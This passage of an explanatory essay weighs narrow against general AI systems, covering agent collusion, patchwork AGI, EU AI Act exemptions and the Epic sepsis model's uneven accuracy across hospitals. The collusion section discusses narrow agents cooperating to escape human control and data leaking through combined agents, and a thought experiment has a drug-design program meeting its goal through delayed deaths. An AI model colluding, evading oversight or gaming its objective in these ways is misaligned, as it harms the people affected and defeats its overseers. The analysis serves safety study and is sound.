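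Whether developers can tell that a system lacks a skill is also an empirical question. They can tell with KataGo that it can't hack a computer, because it outputs only Go moves. With a system that produces free text, developers would have to test for skills such as persuasion or hacking, and they might miss an ability that the system has. Such an ability could be as hard to find as KataGo's weakness against ring attacks was.

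The remaining two premises are that buyers will be content with limited systems and that nobody will connect those systems in a way that restores what each one lacks. Most objections to the argument concern these two.

### Whether tools stay tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that competition will turn tools into agents, partly because human involvement limits speed. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if human checks take up half of a trading system's time, even an infinitely fast algorithm would only double its speed. As programs get faster, people account for a larger share of the delay, so firms gain more by removing them from the process.

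People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", human players consult chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Branwen reports that by about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

Branwen's other reason is that agents can become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem, so it can learn more from the same resources. An agent can also decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool once it has enough experience to know when acting does not help.

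Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to persist. So far Branwen's forecast has been better than Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would work like Google Maps by default. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reports that current agents write and run code, browse the web and send messages, mostly without direct human supervision.

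Drexler replies that companies gain from automating fast, routine choices, but competition gives them little incentive to hand over strategic ones, which are slower and get part of their value from human judgement. People can also guide and monitor a process without approving each step. The argument is plausible for a company that decides once a year which markets to enter, but less convincing in war or finance, where a strategic choice may also be urgent.

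A better answer is that Branwen's objection applies to limits on action, not to limits on competence. A self-driving car is an agent, since nobody approves each turn of the wheel, but it may still be unable to hack computers or persuade people. Karnofsky's version of the argument depends on a person deciding whether to act on the system's answers, and Branwen gives good reasons to expect that people will stop doing this. The narrow agents that Bengio and colleagues describe would still have limited competence without that person.

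However, competition also favours general systems, and this threatens the limits on competence. Bengio and colleagues point out that the leading AI systems are general because a model learns better from many fields than from one, since it can reason by analogy between them. It may even acquire skills that nobody trained it for. Aguirre expects developers with a fixed budget to spend perhaps half of it on general training and the rest on a few specialities. The resulting system would be superhuman in those specialities and have nearly human general intelligence. It might be an excellent product, but it would have broad competence.

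There is a commercial case on the other side. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that the most capable general models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Aguirre notes that developers already distil large models into smaller, specialised ones to save on running costs. (Whether the smaller model really loses the larger one's other abilities is a separate question.)

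Even if hospitals, police forces and most other buyers chose cheap specialised systems, a handful of companies could still build superintelligence, and one such system could be enough for a disaster. The control argument is therefore a reason to restrict general systems, but it does not show that the world will choose narrow ones.

### Collusion and combination

Suppose one narrow agent can persuade people and another can break into computers. Together they might escape human control, though neither could alone. Bengio and colleagues argue that nobody would have to program them to cooperate, because cooperation is the rational choice if both agents can achieve their goals more easily by working together at people's expense.

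Drexler argues that operators can readily prevent collusion, even among superintelligent systems, because it is fragile and depends on conditions that operators can change. They might, for example, have separately developed systems check each other's work and give them no private way to communicate. Collusion also requires systems that have goals and can recognise a potential partner. A mammogram program and a spam filter meet neither condition, though narrow agents that constantly negotiate with other agents might meet both.

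People connect AI systems on purpose, so systems can combine without colluding. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of four agents that produce a financial report together, though none of them can do financial analysis alone. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and a fourth hands out the tasks and writes the summary.

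They suggest that artificial general intelligence might first arrive as a "patchwork" of many agents with complementary skills. Standard protocols already let agents from different makers find each other and exchange work. People might not notice when the network became general, because there would be no single new system to test. The change could also be sudden if someone introduced a program that was much better at dividing up tasks. People might become specialised parts of the network, doing physical jobs for it while the software set the objectives.

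*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) similarly argues that a collection of millions of specialised modules, covering fields such as retinal disease, supply chains and legal documents, should count as general intelligence even though each module is useless outside its own field. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the idea to superintelligence, which it says might emerge from a market of specialised agents that are each already as general as a person.

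Testing agents separately can also miss risks that arise when they are combined. Franco and Gershenson report that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe as a group. For example, one agent may be able to read confidential files but not send messages, while another can send messages but not read the files. If the first can pass text to the second, the files can leak.

Their main result concerns single agents that can run any program on a computer. Such an agent could run a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, run a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe therefore requires predicting whether the harmless program will finish, and computer scientists have long known that no method can do this for every program. So no method can tell safe agents from unsafe ones in every case. Limits on memory and running time make the problem solvable in principle, but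 in the worst case solving it would still take hopelessly long.

This result covers all possible agents, so it does not rule out a proof about a particular one. The obstacle also comes from the programs an agent can run. An ACAS Xu network always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so whether it will finish is never in question. Simple narrow systems have this advantage over agents that can use a general-purpose computer, until someone connects them to such an agent.

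Drexler's and Aguirre's plans depend on combining narrow systems. Aguirre wants composite systems in which people can read what passes between the parts, and only the whole is both general and highly capable. The disagreement is mostly about who combines the systems. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a company designing such a system can build in checks at every connection, but they worry more about networks that nobody designed. They propose keeping agents in closed markets, with vetted channels to the outside and human approval before anything affects the real world. Those measures govern the connections between systems, and limiting each system to a narrow task would not replace them.

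### Harm without any escape

A narrow system might also do great harm while people remain able to switch it off. In a thought experiment from 2014, the makers of a superhuman drug-design program tell it to minimise the number of deaths fifty years from now. Fewer people can die then if fewer are alive, so the program could score well with a drug that passes every trial but causes death or sterility many years later. It would not have to hack or persuade anyone, because doctors would distribute the drug.

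The program's makers could choose a better goal, such as reducing each living patient's risk of death. Regulators could also demand an explanation of how a drug works, and a program with no model of human minds could not invent a false one to mislead them. But the program might output only a molecule and a score, and the score would be accurate by the measure its makers chose.

The example is far-fetched, since it is hard to see where such a program would get reliable data on effects decades ahead. But it involves the same kind of failure as the Ariane accident, where the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. The ability to correct a system protects people only if they discover the problem in time, which a delayed harm can prevent. Misuse is a related danger, since someone could deliberately give a scientific model a harmful goal.

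Some risks do not require the system to have a goal. Persuasion, for instance, could be a narrow skill. Companies can collect huge amounts of data on what changes people's minds, and the data stays useful because human psychology changes slowly. A program that only writes persuasive messages would be easy to switch off, but it could help a political campaign mislead millions of voters. Bengio and colleagues would keep persuasion out of a narrow system's training, but advertisers would pay for a system trained only to persuade.

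Narrow systems could also concentrate power. A dictator needs the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and informers, any of whom might refuse. Separate programs for surveillance, censorship and weapons guidance could greatly reduce the number of people needed. The same programs might make war between major powers more likely, for example if one side thought it could find and destroy the other's nuclear weapons.

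In these cases the systems are under human control, but only a few people have that control. Aguirre accepts that power could still become concentrated after a ban on superintelligence, and proposes separate remedies, including public ownership of large stakes in AI companies and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first.

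## The case that a narrow scope is false comfort

The arguments from testing and from control depend on a narrow system staying narrow once people start using it. Sceptics doubt that it will, for four reasons: a scope usually only describes intended use, a narrow system often cannot detect that an input lies outside its competence, the stakes depend on where an output goes, and people check a system less when it is called "narrow". These objections come from different authors, some of whom still prefer narrow tools to general ones.

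### A scope on paper

Under the EU's AI Act, a system's intended purpose is whatever use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that "reasonably foreseeable misuse" lies outside this purpose by definition. Suppose a company sells schools a spelling checker, and everyone can foresee that some teachers will use its error count to grade essays. Grading is still outside the program's intended purpose, but the definition doesn't require the program to block that use.

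The Commission's draft treats high-risk uses as part of a product's purpose if the provider presents the product as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. A customer who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can also take on the provider's legal duties. These rules settle who is responsible when someone uses a system outside its intended scope. They may deter such use, but they do not stop the software from running.

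Dobbe objects to leaving that responsibility with users. Lay users often cannot recognise a malfunction, and the developers who know about it can foresee the harm. Researchers call the result a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the accident takes the blame for a failure that others could have prevented. Dobbe writes about general-purpose AI, but a nurse who runs a scan from an unsupported machine through a narrow tool is in much the same position.

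Lawmakers can require safeguards beyond a written statement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if they foreseeably and repeatably produce such images and their providers lack adequate safeguards. Providers might clean the training data, train the model to refuse, or filter its outputs, but a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough.

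The objection is weak against a chess program, which can only play chess. It is strongest against systems that accept any input in the right format, as most image classifiers do.

### Inputs that a system does not recognise as foreign

KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% when it was about to lose a ring of stones, and nothing in its output showed that the estimate was wrong.

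A simple classifier shows how the problem arises. Suppose a program for reading scans multiplies each feature of an image by a weight, adds up the results to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability of disease:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. If the hospital buys a scanner that produces images with twice the contrast, every feature doubles. A patient who scored 2 now scores 4, and the program's probability rises to 98%, although the patient is no sicker.

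The program can give an unfamiliar image a probability far above or below 50%, because a probability near 50% means that the evidence for the two answers is balanced, not that the image is unfamiliar. Like the wildflower app, the program has no way to answer "neither", so even a photograph of a cat gets a probability of disease. When a sepsis alert doesn't go off, the staff can't tell from that whether the patient is well or merely unlike the patients in the system's training data.

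Developers can add a separate check that rejects unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 uses fell outside the system's validated scope, and the error rates were 2% inside and 30% outside. Suppose the check rejects 80% of the outside cases and mistakenly rejects 5% of the inside ones. The system then handles about 903 inside cases and 10 outside ones, and makes about 21 errors instead of 34. Staff have to handle the 88 or so rejected cases themselves, more than half of which were within scope. If they get tired of this and loosen the check, errors will rise again.

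So the objection is right about many systems as shipped, but the flaw isn't inherent to narrow systems. A fixed task even helps developers correct it, because they need some idea of what normal inputs look like before they can reject the others. It helps less when dangerous inputs look normal. For example, a filter that could detect the ring positions KataGo misjudges would already contain most of what is needed to fix those misjudgments.

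### Stakes that depend on where an output goes

Many policies on police AI call for extra scrutiny in "high-stakes" uses and accept less elsewhere. Relins and Birks argue that a police force cannot sort its uses this way, because the same output may inform decisions at several levels. A program that ranks incoming reports by urgency may look like routine administration. But if it keeps ranking low a type of crime that mostly affects one part of the population, those victims get worse service, even though no officer decided that they should.

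On this view, the stakes come from how an organisation uses the tool's outputs, not from the tool itself, so they can change even if the software doesn't. For example, a supervisor might start using the urgency ranking to decide how many officers each district needs, and the developer might never hear of it.

Relins and Birks also think that many small uses can matter more than one large one. As a hypothetical example, if 5,000 officers each had AI draft four reports a day and 1% of the drafts left out something important, the force would add 200 flawed records to its files every day. Later investigations, statistics and risk assessments would draw on those files, and an auditor would struggle to trace a bad decision to one missing sentence. Relins and Birks warn that dividing uses into high and low stakes "may offer false comfort" because it directs attention to a few visible applications.

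They make this argument about general-purpose AI, but part of it also applies to narrow tools. If a small, purpose-built classifier produced the urgency ranking, the victims would be no better off. Dobbe's view that safety is a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines leads to the same conclusion, since a developer who examines only the classifier never sees the staffing decision.

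The point about accumulation applies less well to a narrow tool. It depends on officers using AI for almost everything, which is easier with a general model than with a separate tool for each job. A score is also easier to trace than a paragraph. If the force records each ranking, an auditor can later count how often the tool put burglary above domestic abuse and compare the outcomes.

Relins and Birks suggest treating all policing as high-stakes. That would end the arguments about thresholds, but a force with three auditors would still have to decide what to audit first.

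### Article 6(3) and the narrow procedural task

If a label of narrowness lowers scrutiny anywhere, it should do so in the AI Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks, which is part of Article 6(3). Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, in eight areas that include hiring, education, policing and border control. A system for one of these uses can escape the high-risk class if it meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission illustrates each of them in its draft:

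| The system is intended to | Use that could qualify | Use that would not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| perform a narrow procedural task | sorting school applications by the grade applied for | labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" to the decision |
| improve the result of a completed human activity | flagging contradictions in finished work | proposing a substantially different result |
| detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | comparing completed benefit checks for quality control | proposing outcomes for live cases |
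| prepare for an assessment | giving an official the relevant legal provisions | recommending a decision on a particular case |

The third condition also requires proper human review before the system's findings replace or influence the earlier human assessment.

The exemption does not cover profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A system that profiles people always stays in the high-risk class if its use is on the list, however small its task. In one of the Commission's examples, a program that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions might qualify under the third condition, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A program that uses container numbers and routes to assess the risk of imported goods does not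 profile anyone.

According to the draft, there is no separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk, only the provider's own declaration. Meeting a condition is enough to free the provider and its customers from the Act's high-risk duties, including human oversight, even though "certain risks might remain". The provider must still write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the written reasoning, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

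In one of the Commission's examples, a program that detects incomplete forms and starts their return to the applicant could count as performing a narrow procedural task. If it wrongly returned a complete application for a residence permit and the applicant missed a deadline as a result, it would have greatly affected the outcome without evaluating anyone.

The Commission could reasonably reply that such a program no longer qualifies, because under the Act an exempt system must not materially influence a decision. But the provider has to make that judgment before the system goes on the market, when it may not know how strictly an office enforces its deadlines.

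The exemption in Article 6(3) also covers less than its wording suggests. A tool that predicts reoffending is narrow in the everyday sense, but it does not qualify because it profiles people. AI that is classed as high-risk as part of a regulated product does not qualify either. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. In effect, the law exempts systems that have little influence on decisions and uses a narrow task as one sign of that.

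The Commission published the draft guidelines in May 2026. They would not be binding even once final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission had also proposed dropping the registration duty for exempt systems, but the July amendment kept it, with a shorter form, on the grounds that registration remains crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Providers have little to gain from claiming the exemption until then, so it will be some time before anyone can count how many misuse it.

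### What safety researchers leave out

Research agendas can also lower scrutiny of narrow systems. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers technical safety research mainly for general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems "such as self-driving cars".

This is a choice of focus, and the contributors do not present it as a finding that narrow systems are safe. Self-driving cars, for example, are clearly not harmless. But the contributors hope to inform research funding, so the choice could still affect how much attention narrow systems get. It is hard to say whether it does, because carmakers, hospitals and aviation authorities have their own safety researchers, who can decide what to study without a consensus on general-purpose AI.

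The companion report on AI agents starts its list of principles with "least privilege", meaning a system should get no more access than its job requires. So the contributors leave narrow systems out but recommend one kind of narrowness for general ones.

### Whether generality protects

A more radical objection is that narrowness itself can cause accidents. A system trained only on mammograms cannot recognise a damaged file, a surgical implant or a picture of someone's knee. A broader model's training data may have included all three, and the model can also report in words that something is wrong with the image.

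Broad training might lower the error rate outside the validated scope by teaching a model features that hold up across many settings, where a narrow model would rely on quirks of its only dataset. It might also let more errors be caught, because background knowledge could help a model detect that a case is unusual even if it cannot solve it.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI gave the first part well-known support in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained an image model called CLIP to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions. They then compared it with a conventional classifier that had learned only from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. CLIP received the names of the categories but no training on ImageNet's own examples. The two were equally accurate on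 ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the researchers then tested both on other kinds of images:

| Test images | ImageNet classifier | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New photographs collected in the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects in unusual positions and settings | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
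| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 2.7% | 77.1% |

A buyer who saw only the top row would have no reason to prefer either model. The last row overstates the difference, because the people who assembled its photographs chose ones that defeated a conventional classifier. The other rows are harder to dismiss. On sketches, the specialised model lost two thirds of its accuracy, while CLIP lost about a fifth.

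The same research contains evidence for the other side. CLIP recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard test, and a very simple model trained on the raw pixels did better. Digits of that kind were rare in CLIP's training data. So CLIP may have done well on sketches because the internet is full of them, in which case broad training widened the range of images it could handle but did not teach it to handle images outside that range. This may not matter much to users whose cases fall within the range, but it matters a lot to a hospital with a rare type of scanner.

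Fitting a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labelled examples raised the model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%, but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted images. Specialising the model did not make it more robust, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to combine a general model's breadth with a specialist's precision.

These results also come from a five-year-old test on everyday photographs. They show that a broadly trained model can be more robust than a specialised one with the same headline score, but not that today's general models are better than purpose-built programs at reading scans from an unfamiliar hospital or driving in snow.

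A general model that makes fewer errors outside a specialised system's scope may still make more errors overall. Suppose the specialised system errs on 2% of cases inside its validated scope and 30% outside, while the general model errs on 4% and 10%. If 5% of cases fall outside, the specialised system makes 34 errors in 1,000 cases and the general model makes 43. The general model does better only when more than about 9% of cases fall outside. A buyer therefore needs to know how often cases fall outside the scope as well as how each system handles them.

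A general model's warnings about unusual cases may also be unreliable. Relins and Birks cite experiments in which language models gave coherent explanations that did not reflect what had determined their answers. A model might write "this image looks atypical" for reasons unrelated to the image, or explain away a real anomaly. Relins and Birks also cite Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who ran experiments on 19 language models with nearly 77,000 participants and found that training and prompting that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. If a model's warnings are unreliable and its mistakes are convincing, people may catch fewer errors.

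A general model could still give a useful warning about bad inputs. Someone can measure how often it flags them, just as they can with the separate check on a narrow classifier, but they have to do this for the particular job and again when the supplier updates the model. That takes much of the same effort that made narrow tools expensive.

### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts that somebody could in principle observe:

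- **How far does an error rate rise in a new place, and does anyone notice?** People who value narrowness for its testability need the measured rate to hold, or at least need someone to measure it again. Sceptics expect it to get worse while the system looks as confident as before.
- **Do reviewers catch the errors?** Relins and Birks expect so. If people instead defer to a specialised tool, as experiments on automation bias might suggest, a low measured error rate could leave them less prepared for the errors that remain.
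- **Do limits survive daily use?** The control argument would suffer if staff routinely found new uses for narrow tools or linked them to broader ones.
- **How much damage can a system do with few abilities?** Defenders of the control argument can accept many local accidents. Sceptics count those accidents, and the decisions that other people build on a bad output.
- **Does a general model do better on unusual cases, and does it become narrow when someone gives it one job?** If it keeps its wider abilities, it may also keep some of its robustness, along with the risks that a narrow system was supposed to avoid.

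## Whether a measured error rate holds at the next hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software to spot patients at risk. One of the most widely used programs is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. The model uses each patient's records to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour.

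The model has the same task in every hospital, but a hospital that installs it is outside the model's validated scope until somebody measures how well it works there. Hundreds of US hospitals have installed the model, and researchers have tested it at enough of them to show how much its performance on the same task can vary between hospitals.

### What changes between hospitals

Hospitals treat different patients. Sepsis is harder to detect at a cancer centre because many patients there have abnormal temperatures and blood counts for reasons other than infection. In a comparison of nine hospitals, the first version of Epic's sepsis model performed worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once (Malcom, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

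Staff also differ in what they record and when they treat. If one emergency department gets blood counts back within an hour and another takes three, the same patient's record will look different in the two places. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and urine output, across one Swiss and two American collections of intensive care records. Between any two collections, 18 to 29 measurements showed statistically significant differences. The size of the differences matters more, because with over 200,000 hospital stays in the data, even tiny ones can be significant. Between the Swiss and American records, 16 to 18 measurements differed by a medium or large amount, compared with only seven between the two American collections.

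Finally, the disease may be more common at one hospital than another. This label shift changes the share of alarms that are false, as it did with the spam filter.

### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version in 2018, after developing it on records from three healthcare organisations. The company reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who will develop sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who will not. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and a coin flip has 0.5.

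The AUROC measures only how well the scores rank patients, so it is not an error rate. Errors can be counted only once a hospital chooses a threshold, the score at which the software raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms.

Independent tests gave much lower figures than Epic's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. The sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so even the best was below the bottom of Epic's range. At two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the model was only slightly better than chance (0.54 and 0.56).

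Part of the problem was the outcome Epic trained the model to predict. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the developers identified sepsis cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Healthcare Innovation quotes Karandeep Singh, who helped lead a test of the model at the University of Michigan, as saying that billing varies between services and hospitals. So the model learned when staff at three organisations treated and billed for sepsis, and staff at other hospitals do this differently.

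### Why an antibiotic order misleads

Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor sees a feverish patient at noon, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. At 12:15 the model takes in the order and raises the patient's score. At 2 pm the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A test that compares the score with the 2 pm onset will count the higher score as a warning almost two hours ahead, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

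Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the right answer has leaked into the inputs. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They calculated the model's performance three times and left out more of the late scores each time:

| Scores that count | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were right |
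| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any order that suggests sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the scores that could have told a doctor something new, the model did no better than chance.

Leakage does not explain the whole drop. Early in a stay the record contains less information, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. But the AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it relied partly on the orders.

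*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that version 1 flagged only 14.7% of sepsis cases within Epic's recommended six-hour window in two county emergency departments in Houston. Half of the alarms for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. Most of the patients were Hispanic or Black and many were poor, and the researchers think they probably differed from the patients in Epic's original data.

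In response to Kamran and colleagues' findings, Epic told Becker's that other organisations had published on the model's benefits to patients. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* provides some evidence for this, describing a health system where patients got antibiotics a little under an hour sooner with the model's alerts. An alert can help busy staff act on a suspicion they already have, and a test of prediction would miss that benefit.

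### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

The antibiotic order is an example of a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018) describes a well-known case from radiology. Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health.

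A network could identify almost perfectly which institution an X-ray came from. A program that used only this information, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every image from the National Institutes of Health, would have had an AUROC of 0.86. The network trained on both sets scored 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions but only 0.82 on images from a third, in Indiana, where identifying the source of an image no longer helped.

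Adding a second hospital's data to the training set can therefore improve a model's test results without making it work better at new hospitals. Testing on held-back images from the same hospitals will not reveal this, because the shortcut works on those images too.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that networks for reading medical images also take subtler shortcuts, using signs of patients' age, sex and race. Developers could correct the resulting gaps in accuracy between groups on the original data, but the corrections often failed on data from elsewhere.

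### Version 2 in four health systems

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which uses a different type of algorithm and a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers the new version's use in 227,091 hospital encounters (stays or emergency visits) at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model first.

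Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Epic's own figures for version 2, 0.83 to 0.86, were within the range that Wong and colleagues measured.

But the same score meant different things in different places. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases, and staff could not have seen the reason on the screen.

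The practical difference is easier to see in numbers of patients. At Michigan, 4.1% of encounters in the analysis involved sepsis, which is 41 in 1,000. The model catches 60% of them, or about 25. The other 959 patients do not have sepsis, and the model correctly leaves 83% of them alone (its specificity is 0.83), so it raises false alarms for the remaining 17%, or 163. The same calculation for all four systems gives:

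| Per 1,000 encounters | AUROC | Threshold | Sepsis cases | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 64 | 38 | 26 | 112 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 14 | 58 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 39 |

About one alarm in eight is correct at Michigan and about one in five at MetroHealth, even though sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth. The model does better there because its specificity is higher, at 0.96. If Michigan kept its own specificity but had MetroHealth's rate of sepsis, the model would catch 11 cases and raise 167 false alarms. The lower disease rate alone would therefore halve the share of Michigan's alarms that are correct, to about one in 16.

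The model misses 40% of the cases at all four sites because Wong and colleagues set the thresholds that way, but the real share is higher. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases. The speed of a hospital's laboratory therefore affects how many patients the model can help.

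### How the way of counting changes the result

The table counts each encounter once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and can raise many alarms for one patient. When Wong and colleagues counted every score separately, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alarms to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. (Whether people keep paying attention to such alarms is a separate question.)

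In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 at three hospitals near Boston without local tuning. Its AUROC was 0.86 per patient, with six false alarms for every true one, and 0.62 per prediction, with 24 false alarms for every true one. The usual per-patient method uses only each patient's highest score. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took that score from the eight hours before onset, so the per-patient count left out any false alarms earlier in the stay.

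Muting repeat alarms for eight hours, which many hospitals do, lowered the AUROC further, to 0.53. An early false alarm can mute a later correct one.

The definition of the disease matters about as much as the choice of hospital. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 in 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing the scores to staff. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions they used. All three are in common use, for disease surveillance, research and quality reporting.

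Accuracy also varied within the hospitals. For predicting sepsis in the next eight hours, the model's AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill and patients are harder for the model to tell apart. A single figure for a hospital can therefore overstate the model's accuracy for the sickest patients.

### Drift at a single hospital

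Even at one site, patients and habits change over time. When the change is gradual, engineers call it drift. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two years of emergency visits to a hospital in Western Australia. The model estimated each patient's chance of admission, and the hospital could add up these chances to forecast how many beds it would need. The researchers then ran the model on records from the next six years.

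Its AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly better than in training, but the average error in the bed forecast rose from almost zero to 7.4 beds a day. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed this error, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The hospital saw about 208 emergency patients a day. If the model overestimated each one's chance of admission by 3.6 percentage points, the order would stay the same and the forecast would be too high by 7.5 beds.

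Retraining the model every three or six months cut the error to between 4 and 4.5 beds. The error still grew over the years, perhaps because each retraining used all the old data, so recent changes carried little weight.

Updating a model does not always restore its accuracy. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) followed three models for ten years, one each for predicting death, readmission and pneumonia. All three became less accurate. An automatic system recalibrated them whenever their predicted risks differed too much from the actual rates, but it restored the accuracy of only the readmission model.

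Dutta and colleagues saw no drift in Epic's version 2 over about six months. This is reassuring, but the period is too short to settle much, because the largest errors in the Australian simulation appeared after several years.

### Detecting a change before the outcomes are known

A hospital can't measure an error rate until it knows what happened to the patients. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, tested a way to get an earlier warning. They used records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death within two weeks.

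The method compares the model's recent outputs with its outputs on older patients. It warns the hospital if the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, and it doesn't need to know which patients died. It detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, and others when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. It did not detect a shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage. A model trained at teaching hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but not the other way around.

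Subasri and colleagues then updated the model whenever the method detected a shift, which worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule. They report that this raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with an unchanged model. It is more credible that the updates helped than that they helped this much, which is hard to believe because a perfect model's AUROC is only 0.5 higher than a coin flip's.

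Methods of this kind can miss concept drift. If a new treatment makes the same kinds of patients more likely to survive, the model's predictions may look the same as before but become wrong. A hospital can detect this only by checking outcomes.

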